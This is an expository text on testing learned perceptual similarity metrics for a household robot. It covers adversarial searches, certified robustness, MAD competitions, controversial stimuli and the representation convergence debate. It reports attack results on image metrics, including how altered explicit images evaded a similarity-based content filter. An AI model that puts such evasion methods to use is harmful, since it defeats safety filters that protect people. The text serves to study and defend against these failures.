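The limit ε should be small enough that people don't notice the change. The usual method starts from a tiny random δ. It computes the gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel value to increase the distance fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. If δ is now beyond the limit, the method pulls it back inside, and then it repeats the process. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) ran this kind of search against LPIPS, where a distance above 0.5 normally means a visible difference. The search moved nearly every picture in the test set more than 0.5 from its original without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05.

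In a variant of the search, the tester takes a triplet that people have judged and alters the reference picture to try to reverse the metric's answer. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports this attack on DreamSim, then the leading metric of its kind. DreamSim agreed with people on 96.16% of comparisons when the pictures were unaltered, but on 46.27%, 16.66% and 0.93% under perturbations of size 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Random guessing would score 50%, so at size 2.0 the attack controlled nearly every answer. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about 1.3 of its 255 brightness levels.

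Metrics have improved since then, but mainly on ordinary images. In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) tested TOPIQ (2024) and their own metric, also called BiRQA, both of which rate a distorted image against its original. TOPIQ's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.938 with human ratings, and BiRQA's had a correlation of 0.954. Under the most damaging of four attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, the correlation fell to 0.269 for TOPIQ and 0.295 for BiRQA.

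These searches use gradients, so the tester needs the network itself. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, also tried a search that needs only the metric's outputs. It tries changes to a single pixel, keeps those that increase the distance most, and varies them further. They used 12,227 triplets on which all the human judges had agreed, and altered the picture that people had called closer. The table gives the share of each metric's initially correct rankings that each search reversed.

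| Metric | Search with gradients | One pixel, answers only |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 100% | 31% |
| SSIM (a fixed formula) | 54% | 18% |

Even without access to a metric's answers, a tester can prepare altered pictures using another metric and then try them on the first. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered pictures by attacking LPIPS, mostly by shifting pixels very slightly. After they altered the pictures further with a gradient search on LPIPS, the pictures reversed between 10% and 43% of the correct answers of 18 other metrics and versions, so keeping a metric's weights secret is a weak defence.

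People must confirm that the altered picture looks the same as the original, since otherwise a change in the metric's output may be correct. Ghildyal and Liu inspected their altered pictures by eye and discarded the doubtful ones. A stricter test would show judges both versions and ask which one was altered. If they do no better than chance over a few hundred trials, the change is invisible for practical purposes. This check matters most for quality ratings, because even a slight perturbation can shift the score people would give, as Gushchin and colleagues point out.

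### False matches

To find a false match, the tester instead looks for an item x′ whose embedding is very close to that of x, although people see an important difference between the two. This is harder to write as an optimisation problem. The tester can easily minimise ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, but checking that the difference matters to people requires the intended metric, which nobody can write down. Testers avoid this problem by introducing the difference before the search begins.

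People searching for failures can start with an unrelated picture and alter it invisibly until its embedding moves where they want it. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, did this to filters that recognise explicit images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. They moved the embeddings of explicit images towards those of 16 harmless ones, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. With DreamSim as the metric, the share of explicit images that the filter caught fell from 95.6% to 5.4%. The search needed access to the metric's gradients but not to the filter's collection. To confirm a failure, people only have to check that the altered image is still explicit.

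*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark (2025)* describes attacks that simultaneously made altered copies of a photograph score as less similar to the original and unrelated photographs score as more similar to it. Before the attack, SSCD, a model built to detect copies, had a 98.6% chance of scoring a random matching pair as more alike than a random unrelated pair. Changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels reduced that chance to 5.7%. The same attack was noticeably less effective against DINOv2, a more accurate general-purpose model, though an attack designed for DINOv2 would probably have done more damage.

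Some false matches arise before the network receives the picture, because most systems first shrink it to a standard size. If shrinking replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with its average, the pairs (100, 140), (140, 100) and (120, 120) all become 120, so fine dark and light stripes turn into plain grey. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used this effect to build pairs of images that call for opposite answers to the same question but are identical, bit for bit, after resizing. They worked with the exact integer arithmetic of resizing software in current use. Of 20 configurations, 17 allowed such pairs. For the other three, they proved that their method could not produce any, though another method might.

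This search requires only the resizing settings, not the metric's gradients or outputs. Training cannot remove the failures it finds, because any metric applied after resizing must give a distance of zero to two images that resizing makes identical. If the handwriting on an envelope disappears when the robot shrinks its photographs, the owners need to preserve more detail in the images before a better metric can help.

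A pixel search can show that the metric depends on something people cannot see, but the robot moves objects and cannot set individual pixels, so the owners should also search among things the robot could do. They could list the changes they have ruled out, such as discarding letters, medicines or keepsakes, and have a simulator generate thousands of plans that each include one of them. The simulator would vary the lighting, the clutter and whatever else the robot tidies on the same trip. The owners then sort the plans by learned distance and check the fifty with the smallest distances for false matches. This search only requires querying the metric.

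### How the method of search affects the verdict

Another way to find false matches is to start from random noise and adjust it until its embedding matches that of a chosen picture. If people think the result looks like the chosen picture, the network seems to ignore roughly what people ignore. Researchers who tried this reached conflicting conclusions about whether the later layers of image networks are human-like. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, traced most of the conflict to the quantity that the searches minimised:

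‖g(t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(t)‖ + λ·R(x)

Here t is the chosen picture, x is the picture under construction, and g gives the network's representation. The first term makes the two representations match. The optional second term, R, says what else the search should aim for. Some researchers had left it out, and others had used it to favour smooth, natural-looking pictures. Nanda and colleagues added a third version, which makes x look as different from t as possible. They counted a result as human-like if it was closer to t than to the noise the search had started from. These are some of their scores for networks trained on small photographs:

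| Network | No extra term | Favouring natural pictures | Favouring different-looking pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, trained on attacked images | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| InceptionV3, trained on attacked images | 23% | 65% | 3% |
| VGG16, trained on attacked images | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 0% | 21% | 1% |

The networks are the same in every column. VGG16 looks fairly human-like in the second column but not at all in the others, and ResNet18's large lead over InceptionV3 in the first column shrinks to 14 points in the second.

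The third column needs some care because it uses LPIPS in place of human judges. The search was designed to increase the LPIPS difference, and the results were then scored with LPIPS, so low scores were close to guaranteed. Since LPIPS is itself easy to fool, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the pictures looked different. The published examples do look very different, but the surveys of human judges covered only pictures made without an extra term. Even for those pictures, LPIPS could differ greatly from human judgment. For one network, people judged 99.5% of the results to be closer to the chosen picture, compared with 54% under LPIPS. Still, LPIPS ranked the networks in much the same order as people did.

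The scoring rule is also lenient. It would count a picture of the living room without the letters as a success, because that picture is far closer to the original room than to random noise. The robot's owners should ask whether the two rooms differ in any way they would mind.

The right search depends on what the tester wants to claim. To compare two networks, Nanda and colleagues recommend leaving out the extra term, because the worst-case search makes nearly every network look equally bad. For the robot, the worst case matters, because its planning also favours small distances. A term that favours natural pictures helps keep the search inside the domain of use, but a good score then applies only to the pictures the term allowed. The owners should choose the search before they see any results, and people should judge what it finds.

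### Limiting how fast the embedding can change

False gaps arise because a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the embedding. A network of 27 layers that each doubled a difference would magnify it about 134 million times. Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from 27 layers that cannot magnify differences at all, so the whole network obeys

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. This one was trained to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then refined on human comparisons. Every embedding f(x) has length 1, and the distance between x and y is 1 − f(x)·f(y), where the dot means multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results.

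This makes it possible to prove that an answer will survive any perturbation up to a certain size. Let a be the reference picture, p the alternative that people judged closer, and n the other one. The metric's margin is the amount by which it agrees with them:

M = d(a, n) − d(a, p) = f(a)·(f(p) − f(n))

Adding δ to the reference changes the margin by (f(a + δ) − f(a))·(f(p) − f(n)). Such a product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and the first length is at most ‖δ‖. The margin can therefore fall by at most ‖δ‖·‖f(p) − f(n)‖, and the answer stands as long as

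‖δ‖ < M / ‖f(p) − f(n)‖

The right-hand side is the *certified radius*. If the distances from a are 0.3 to p and 0.5 to n, the margin is 0.2. If the embeddings of p and n are 0.8 apart, the radius is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. When those embeddings are closer together, a shift in the reference changes both distances more similarly, so the comparison is harder to reverse.

A threshold can have a certificate too. If the robot's network were 1-Lipschitz and used straight-line distance, then by the triangle inequality, perturbing one photograph by δ could change a distance by at most ‖δ‖. The plan that ends with the letters gone has a distance of 4.4 and the threshold is 4.1, so no perturbation smaller than 0.3 could get that plan approved.

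The guarantee costs agreement. LipSim matched people on 85.58% of natural comparisons, about 10.6 points fewer than DreamSim, but it held up far better under attack:

| Size of perturbation | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.16% | 85.58% |
| 0.5 | 46.27% | 82.89% |
| 1.0 | 16.66% | 79.82% |
| 2.0 | 0.93% | 72.20% |
| 3.0 | 0.93% | 61.84% |

These results come from particular attacks, so they give only a maximum for LipSim's worst-case score. The certificate gives a minimum, which is much lower. It covered 62.88% of comparisons at size 0.14, 35.36% at 0.28 and 11.18% at 0.42. Training for wider margins raised the figure at 0.28 to 44.90% but lowered natural agreement to 82.89%.

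Training a metric on attacked images lowers its agreement with people less than methods that guarantee robustness do, but it gives no such guarantee. Croce and colleagues retrained CLIP, a model that links images with text, so that its embeddings changed little under attack. This raised its agreement with people on unattacked images from 87.2% to between 90.6% and 92.3%, depending on the method, and they suggest the reason is that the training suppresses features people don't use. After they refined the model on human comparisons, it agreed with people on 95.3% of unattacked comparisons and 81.6% under perturbations of size 3.0. On a second dataset, made of small distorted patches, attacks of the same size still reduced the refined model's agreement from 74.9% to 20.1%. Gushchin and colleagues' version of such training raised BiRQA's correlation under its most damaging attack from 0.295 to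 0.597, and lowered it on unattacked images only from 0.954 to 0.941.

### What a certificate proves

A network that gives every photograph the same embedding is perfectly stable, because no perturbation can change its distances. But it also gives every plan a distance of zero, so the robot would approve them all. Something close to this happens in practice. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tested ways to protect perceptual hashes, which are short image fingerprints meant to survive small edits, and found that one hash already had a 100% collision rate on unrelated images in the configuration tested.

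A constant metric gets a certified score of zero in LipSim, because the score counts only comparisons that the metric gets right by a positive margin, and a constant metric has no margin. The owners should therefore measure the share of answers that are both correct and certified, rather than stability alone.

A limit on false gaps can also force false matches. A 1-Lipschitz network can never place two photographs farther apart than the distance between their pixel values. Suppose the robot replaces an envelope of old letters with an envelope of advertising that looks the same except for the handwriting. If the handwriting covers 200 pixels, or 600 colour values, and each value changes by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel distance is 0.1 × √600 ≈ 2.4. With a threshold of 4.1, the robot will approve the swap however well its makers trained the network. A veto is possible only if the threshold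 is below 2.4.

Calling a change "imperceptible" also presupposes a distance, as the definition of an adversarial example did. LipSim's certificate uses straight-line distance between pixel values. In a 224 by 224 image, a radius of 0.25 allows a change of one brightness level in about 4,060 of the 150,528 values, or 2.7% of them. If the evening light dims every value by 0.1, the image moves a distance of about 39. The owners would say that it is the same room, and their list of predictions requires the learned metric to give a distance close to zero, but the certificate doesn't cover a change that large.

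When a learned metric defines which changes count as small, a guarantee against small changes can be no better than the metric is at predicting which changes people notice. Some researchers had trained classifiers to withstand any change that LPIPS scored below 0.5. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked these classifiers with changes limited instead by R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained on attacked images. Under the stronger type of attack, one classifier's accuracy fell from an already poor 9.8% to 0.2%, with changes that they describe as invisible. Part of the drop may come from the scales, since a limit of 0.5 need not allow the same amount of change on both metrics.

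### What a failed search is worth

A confirmed failure proves that the metric can fail but doesn't show how often. A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret, because the metric may be sound or the search may have been weak. In Ghildyal and Liu's table, a gradient-based attack reversed 21% of DISTS's correct answers, and changing one pixel reversed 67%. A tester who used only the gradient-based attack would have ranked DISTS the most robust of the four metrics.

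Later attacks may also find more failures than the first. The LipSim paper reported 61.84% agreement under perturbations of size 3.0. Croce and colleagues attacked two refined versions of LipSim at that size and measured 46.6% and 53.1%. These may not be the version tested in the LipSim paper, since the scores on unperturbed inputs differed, so a stronger search may explain only part of the gap.

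Croce and colleagues checked their own failed attacks in three ways that any tester can copy:

- They raised the limit on the perturbation until agreement fell to zero. If a search fails even when it may change the picture beyond recognition, the search is broken.
- They gave the search more steps, and it did little more damage.
- They tried a search that uses only the metric's answers. If it had beaten the gradient search, the gradients would have been misleading.

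Finding no false match among many items is limited evidence that the metric produces none. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) checked the distances between embeddings of sampled DNA sequences, and warns that this check cannot exclude exact or near collisions outside the sample. The 3/*n* bound for random testing does not apply to an adversarial search, because the search does not draw its inputs at random from the domain of use.

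What a failed search is worth depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose the owners think there is a 50% chance that the metric has a serious fault, and their search would find such a fault 90% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If a search would find an existing fault only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance of a fault only from 50% to 44%. The starting estimate matters as much. Attackers have found failures in every undefended learned metric described here, so 99% may be a fairer starting estimate than 50%. In that case, even if a search that would find an existing fault 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still 91%.

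The owners can estimate the 90% by asking the manufacturer to plant faults. The manufacturer trains twenty copies of the metric, each with a different blind spot, such as ignoring anything made of paper, and gives them to a tester who does not know what the blind spots are. If the tester finds 18, the search catches about 90% of faults like these. This estimate is better than none, but it is probably too high, because faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

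When a search finds failures, the manufacturer will want to add them to the training data. Some should be held out so that the owners can check whether the repair covers similar cases or only the examples used in training. The tester also has to search the repaired metric again, because the earlier search targeted the network as it was before the repair.

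## Comparing rival metrics where they disagree

After a few rounds of repair and retraining, the manufacturer will have several versions of the robot's metric, and the owners will have to choose one. Agreement scores may not help much. Suppose two versions give the same answer to 475 of 500 randomly chosen comparisons. Human answers to those 475 affect both versions' scores equally, so only the other 25 can help the owners choose. If people agree with one version on 15 of those and with the other on 10, the agreement scores differ by one percentage point.

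The owners would learn more from 500 questions on which the versions conflict. Suppose they start out thinking the two versions are equally likely to be right, and that a judge gives the right metric's answer 83% of the time. One answer to a disputed question raises the probability of the version it matches from 50% to 83%, and a second answer matching the same version raises it to 96%. An answer to an undisputed question leaves it at 50%. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes experiments that apply this reasoning by choosing each new question according to how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about which model is right.

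### Having people settle the disagreements

In the forum discussion of distance functions, one commenter proposed using a more accurate model to attack a less accurate one. A program searches for inputs on which the two models disagree, for instance by following the gradient of their disagreement, and paid workers flag those that the less accurate model got wrong. The commenter expected that model to be at fault in most cases. That expectation is reasonable for disagreements in an ordinary sample, but a search for the strongest disagreements could also find rare inputs on which the more accurate model fails, so the workers' judgments are needed to tell which model is wrong.

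The commenter added that ordinary adversarial examples already fit this description. In their case, the more accurate model is a rule that gives each picture the label of the nearest labelled picture. This rule is poor in general but reliable very close to the labelled pictures.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed the same idea for comparing models of human vision. If two models give incompatible answers about an image, any answer a person gives is evidence against at least one of them. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, whereas in adversarial probing the tester has to assume that an alteration has left the right answer unchanged.

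One study compared nine models that recognise handwritten digits. To find an image that model A would classify as a 7 and model B as a 3, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, B's probability for 3, one minus A's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. Thirty people then rated 720 such images and 100 ordinary digits. When both models were standard classifiers, the image usually didn't look like any digit, which counted against both. The model that best predicted people's ratings had learned how images of each digit vary, instead of only how to tell the digits apart.

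People can reject both answers here because there are ten digits and an image may show none of them. A triplet comparison has only two possible answers, so when two metrics disagree, one of them always matches the judge, even if its distances are badly wrong.

### Holding one metric fixed

In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) test the distances of two rival metrics more directly. They find two items that one metric places equally far from a reference and the other places at very different distances, then ask people whether they see a difference.

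Their introductory example compares two formulas for the contrast between a grey square and its background. One formula uses the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the starting picture has a square with brightness 40 on a background with brightness 20.

| Picture | Background | Square | Difference | Difference ÷ background |
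|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| P | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Q | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| R | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| S | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

P and Q have the same contrast under the difference formula but differ as much as possible under the other formula. If people consistently see more contrast in P, the difference formula is wrong. R and S test the other formula in the same way.

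With photographs, nobody can work out these extremes by hand, so a program searches for them:

1. Take a reference picture x and add random noise to get a starting picture y.
2. Compute g₁ and g₂, the directions in which changing y would increase each metric's distance from x fastest.
3. Remove from g₂ the part that would change the first metric's distance: g = g₂ − ((g₂·g₁)/(g₁·g₁))·g₁.
4. Move y a small step along g to increase the second metric's distance, or against g to decrease it.
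5. Correct y slightly along the first metric's gradient, so that the first distance returns to its starting value.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the picture stops changing. Doing this once upwards and once downwards gives two pictures.
7. Swap the metrics and repeat, which gives two more.
8. Show people each two pictures along with the reference, and ask which is better or closer.

For example, if g₁ is (1, 1) and g₂ is (2, 0), step 3 gives (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1), which is at right angles to g₁. A small step in that direction hardly changes the first distance. Step 5 is needed because the set of pictures at a fixed distance is usually curved, so even a step at right angles to g₁ drifts off it.

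Wang and Simoncelli used the method to compare mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between pixel values, with SSIM, a formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. They made 200 pairs of pictures from ten photographs, each with ten levels of noise. Five people, one of them an author, judged every pair twice. At low noise, nobody could tell the pictures in a pair apart. At medium and high noise, people reliably chose the same picture when the two had equal mean squared error, but much less reliably when the two had equal SSIM. SSIM therefore matched people's judgments better, though still imperfectly.

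At high noise, the five people disagreed strongly about the pairs with equal SSIM. An even split between two pictures can mean that people see no difference, or that they see a large one and disagree about which picture is worse. This is another reason for the robot's owners to look at their answers separately. If one would much rather lose the letters and the other the spice rack, a metric that gives both losses the same distance is wrong for each of them.

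If people see a clear difference between the two pictures, the metric that scored them equally is wrong. If they see no difference, the search may have been too weak. Testers can partly check this from how far the search moved the other metric. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) reports such a check on 30 photographs for several perceptual metrics, with the pixel error held fixed. As the permitted error grew, the best SSIM values stayed close to the maximum of 1 and the worst approached 0, so the search was clearly working.

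Sometimes the comparison reveals faults in both metrics. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023) ran the competition between LPIPS and their own metric, LASI, which needs no training and describes each pixel by how best to predict it from its neighbours. Each metric gave equal distances to pictures that plainly differed in quality. The kinds of visible flaw differed between the two metrics, so the researchers suggest combining them.

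The same thing can happen with the two simple distances from the robot's original example. The room without the letters was at (4, 0), and straightening the cushions moved the room towards (3, 3). Suppose that the more thorough the straightening, the farther the room moves in that direction.

| Metric held fixed at 4 | Letters gone | Straightening that gets the same distance | The other metric's distances |
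|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | (4, 0) | (2.83, 2.83) | 4 and 2.83 |
| King's | (4, 0) | (4, 4) | 4 and 5.66 |

The owners would mind losing the letters far more than either amount of straightening, so both metrics are wrong.

For a real robot, choosing disputed plans from a large collection makes more sense than building them pixel by pixel. Pictures built by following gradients can look highly unnatural, as Wang and Simoncelli acknowledge, and then it's unclear whether a metric's failure on them matters. Ma and colleagues, in *Group MAD Competition*, instead chose pairs from 94,880 distorted versions of 4,744 photographs, which let them compare 16 metrics. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applies the same approach to image classifiers. It starts from a large set of unlabelled pictures, because people only have to label the few on which the classifiers disagree most. The robot's simulator could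 generate 10,000 plans, and a program could pick out the ones that one version of the metric scores alike and another scores very differently.

### Choosing pairs for several candidates

A *controversial pair* is a pair of items chosen because candidate metrics give conflicting answers about it. With six candidates there are 15 possible contests between two of them, and a pair that settles one contest may be useless for the rest. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, therefore choose a whole set of pairs at once. They score a possible set ξ by its *utility*:

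U(ξ) = Σₘ p(m) · f( ψ(ỹᵐ, ŷᵐ) − max ψ(ỹᵐ, ŷᵏ) ), where the maximum is over every candidate k other than m

The formula supposes that each candidate m in turn is the right one, and calculates how clearly an experiment with these pairs would show it:

- p(m) is the probability that m is right. Before any judgments, all candidates get the same probability.
- ỹᵐ is the list of distances that m gives to the pairs in ξ, standing in for people's answers.
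- ŷᵐ is the same list from a second copy of m, trained from a different random start, and ŷᵏ is the list from a rival candidate.
- ψ measures how well one list predicts another. In these experiments it is the average correlation within small groups of pairs.
- f(x) = −e^(−10x), which penalises a set heavily if a rival would beat the right candidate, and gives little extra credit for a very wide lead.

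Suppose there are two candidates and two possible sets of pairs. With the first set, the right candidate would lead by 0.5 if it were candidate 1, but would trail by 0.1 if it were candidate 2. With the second set, it would lead by 0.15 in either case. The first set has the larger average lead, 0.2 against 0.15, but its utility is −(0.007 + 2.718)/2 ≈ −1.36, compared with −0.22 for the second. The method therefore chooses the second set, which would identify the right candidate whichever one it was.

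The second copy is there because networks that differ only in their random initialization can give different distances, as the versions of BERT did. Without it, the search might choose pairs that reveal the quirks of one trained copy. A program then adjusts the items to increase the utility.

Golan, Guo and colleagues compared six networks as models of how alike two faces look. Ninety people arranged pairs of faces by dissimilarity, 30 for each of three sets of pairs. The first set was random, the second had evenly spread differences, as a careful experimenter might choose by hand, and the third was controversial, meaning that the networks disagreed about its pairs. One network significantly beat all the others on the controversial set, but none did on the other two sets. The winning network had learned *inverse rendering*, which means working out the settings that a graphics program used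 to draw a face.

People's answers to the evenly spread set were highly consistent, and all six networks came close to the noise ceiling. Someone who tested only one network would have seen a good score but learned very little from it.

### Six networks and 864 people

The winner had an advantage because the graphics program it had learned to invert also generated the test faces. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, ran a much larger experiment with more kinds of face. They again used six VGG-16 networks that differed in their training tasks and images. None was trained on human similarity judgments.

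| Network | Task it learned | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Photo identifier | Name the person | Photographs of faces |
| Synthetic identifier | Name the person | Computer-drawn faces |
| Photo autoencoder | Compress a picture and rebuild it | Photographs of faces |
| Synthetic autoencoder | Compress a picture and rebuild it | Computer-drawn faces |
| Inverse renderer | Recover shape, texture, expression, pose and light | Computer-drawn faces |
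| Object classifier | Name the kind of object | Photographs of objects |

The test used three kinds of faces: computer-drawn faces looking straight ahead, computer-drawn faces turned 45 degrees apart, and photorealistic faces from an image generator. For each kind, Guo and colleagues made 12 random sets and 12 controversial sets, 72 sets in all, and 12 people judged each set. Each set contained 72 pairs of faces in groups of six pairs. Participants dragged the pairs in a group along a vertical scale, from "same person" to the most dissimilar pair in the group, and did every group twice.

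The researchers then computed the rank correlation between each person's ordering and each network's. Each layer of a network gives its own distances, so for each person they used the layer that best predicted the orderings of the other 11 people who judged the same set. This kept a network from gaining an advantage from a layer chosen using the same answers it was tested on.

| Kind of face | Random pairs | Controversial pairs |
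|---|---|---|
| Drawn, facing forward | No two networks differed significantly | The synthetic identifier and synthetic autoencoder did worse than the other four |
| Drawn, turned | The inverse renderer, synthetic identifier and photo autoencoder each beat the photo identifier and synthetic autoencoder | The inverse renderer and photo autoencoder beat the other four |
| Photorealistic | The photo identifier beat the other five | The photo identifier and object classifier beat the other four |

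On turned faces, the inverse renderer's lead over the synthetic autoencoder grew from 0.07 on random pairs to 0.31 on controversial ones, measured in Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation. If the weaker network had a correlation of 0.30, the stronger one would have a correlation of about 0.36 on random pairs and 0.55 on controversial ones. Both leads had about the same standard error, and the number of judgments needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead. For this comparison, one judgment of a controversial pair was therefore about as informative as 20 judgments of random pairs.

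The controversial pairs mostly enlarged the differences between networks without changing their order, but the kind of face did change it. The photo identifier was fifth of six on controversial pairs of turned, drawn faces but strongest overall on photorealistic faces. Middle layers did best on forward-facing drawn faces, while late layers did best on photorealistic faces in the two networks that predicted them well. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the results, the inverse renderer, photo identifier and object classifier did better than the rest and did not differ significantly from each other. The inverse renderer had beaten all five rivals in 2022, but it no longer did so, even on forward-facing drawn faces.

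All six networks stayed below the noise ceiling. For forward-facing faces, the gap between the ceiling and the best network was 0.14 on random pairs and 0.25 on controversial ones. For turned faces, it was about 0.5 on both. Turning the heads therefore widened this gap more than choosing controversial pairs did, although the controversial pairs distinguished the networks from one another better.

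Guo and colleagues note that they used only one network for each task, so some of the differences may come from details of training or from how closely the training pictures resembled the test faces. The robot's owners should run the comparison separately for each part of the domain of use, because the version that does best in the living room by day could do worst in the kitchen by lamplight.

### Testing the procedure on a known answer

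Before trusting such a comparison, the owners can test it on simulated judgments for which they know the correct metric. They pick one candidate, simulate judges who follow it but make realistic mistakes, run the whole procedure on the simulated answers, and check whether that candidate wins. Repeating this for every candidate gives the *recovery rate*, the share of trials in which the procedure finds the correct metric.

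In this simulation, the two versions give the same answer to 95% of random questions, and judges follow the right version 83% of the time. If the procedure asks 20 random questions and breaks ties by tossing a coin, it picks the right version about 72% of the time. More than a third of these trials include no disputed questions, so the coin decides. If all 20 questions are disputed, the procedure picks the right version more than 99.9% of the time. Real disputed questions may be harder to judge than random ones, and the simulation should allow for that.

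Guo and colleagues trained three copies of each network to make this test fair. One copy supplied the simulated truth while the program designed the pairs, another represented the candidate, and the third, which was not used in the design, supplied the truth for the recovery test. They added random noise to the third copy's distances and counted how often the test identified the right network, regardless of which layer the distances came from. The controversial sets gave higher recovery rates than the random sets for all three kinds of face. The same was true in 2022, especially with noisy answers. Some of the advantage in 2026 may come from selection, because the researchers made 36 controversial sets for each kind of face and kept 12, chosen partly for their recovery rates.

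A recovery test can also show that a popular procedure is unreliable. Researchers often adjust each candidate to human judgments before comparing them, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did when they fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how this adjustment affects the comparison. They fitted such a transformation to each of 20 vision models, using 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgments. They then used each model in turn to simulate answers to random triplets, with randomness set to match human inconsistency, and refitted the transformations of all 20 models to those answers from scratch.

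With more answers, the model that had produced them won more often, but the recovery rate levelled off below 80%, even with millions of triplets. Guessing would give 5%, so the procedure is still quite informative. But its mistakes were systematic. Some models tended to win on answers that others had produced, and some tended to lose on their own. Avitan and Golan trace this mainly to how much the fitting changes a model's distances and how many independent directions the fitted embedding uses. Fitting makes every candidate a better predictor, and in doing so removes some of the differences that would distinguish them.

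The owners can still use fitting to get good predictions, but the manufacturer should finish fitting each version before anyone chooses the controversial pairs, and should not refit it to the answers used to choose between the versions. Golan, Guo and colleagues say their method also works for fitted models, as long as the fitting is already complete.

### When the candidates agree

A search may turn up hardly any disputed pairs. Whether that is good news depends on why the candidates agree.

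Rival metrics may agree because they all reflect real structure in the world. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed that the world has *natural abstractions*, summaries that a wide range of learners would arrive at because they capture most of what affects distant things. A gas contains a vast number of molecules, but its effects on distant objects depend almost entirely on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. If distinctions like "letter" and "cushion" are natural in this sense, any good learner should acquire them, and people should recognise them.

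The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) makes the related claim that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to.

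Larger models can score as more similar than smaller ones even when their representations are no more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated embeddings, by an amount that grows with the number of embedding dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

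To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model's list, so that its embedding of a cat might be compared with the other's embedding of a bridge. They did this many times, repeating the search for the best layer and recomputing the score each time, to find out what scores chance alone produces. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared from measures that compare whole embeddings. It survived in measures of whether an item has the same nearest neighbours in two models, although the distances did not match between models, even among near neighbours.

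If this is right, convergence gives the robot's owners some reason to trust an answer about which of several rooms is most like the original, but no reason to trust a threshold of 4.1.

The result is in dispute. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting for the search over layers can itself remove the trend, which leaves open whether whole embeddings converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on one common similarity measure, while trained models scored 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so similarity that high can come from a shared design.

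*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) explains the agreement differently. An *Umwelt* is the world as a particular kind of creature perceives it, given its senses, body and needs. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, and neither view is the correct one. On this account, systems represent the world similarly to the extent that they develop under similar constraints. Today's vision models share many constraints. They learn from photographs that people took of places where people live, they learn categories that people named, and their architectures borrow from ideas about human vision.

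The two explanations make different predictions about the remaining differences. If all good systems approach one best representation, the differences should be errors that shrink as systems improve. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. Species differ in ways that suit how they live, people differ with language and experience, and most standard image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. They accept that some representations may be universal, such as that of a solid obstacle. To test the two explanations, they propose comparing models whose data, goals and designs differ much more than those of current models, which nobody has yet done on a large scale.

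The hypothesis is partly reassuring for the owners, because models trained on human-centred data should draw many of the distinctions people draw. But even a metric with all the right distinctions would also need the right weights for them, and those differ between the two households in the earlier example. The metrics could therefore agree on what a letter is and still be equally wrong about this one.

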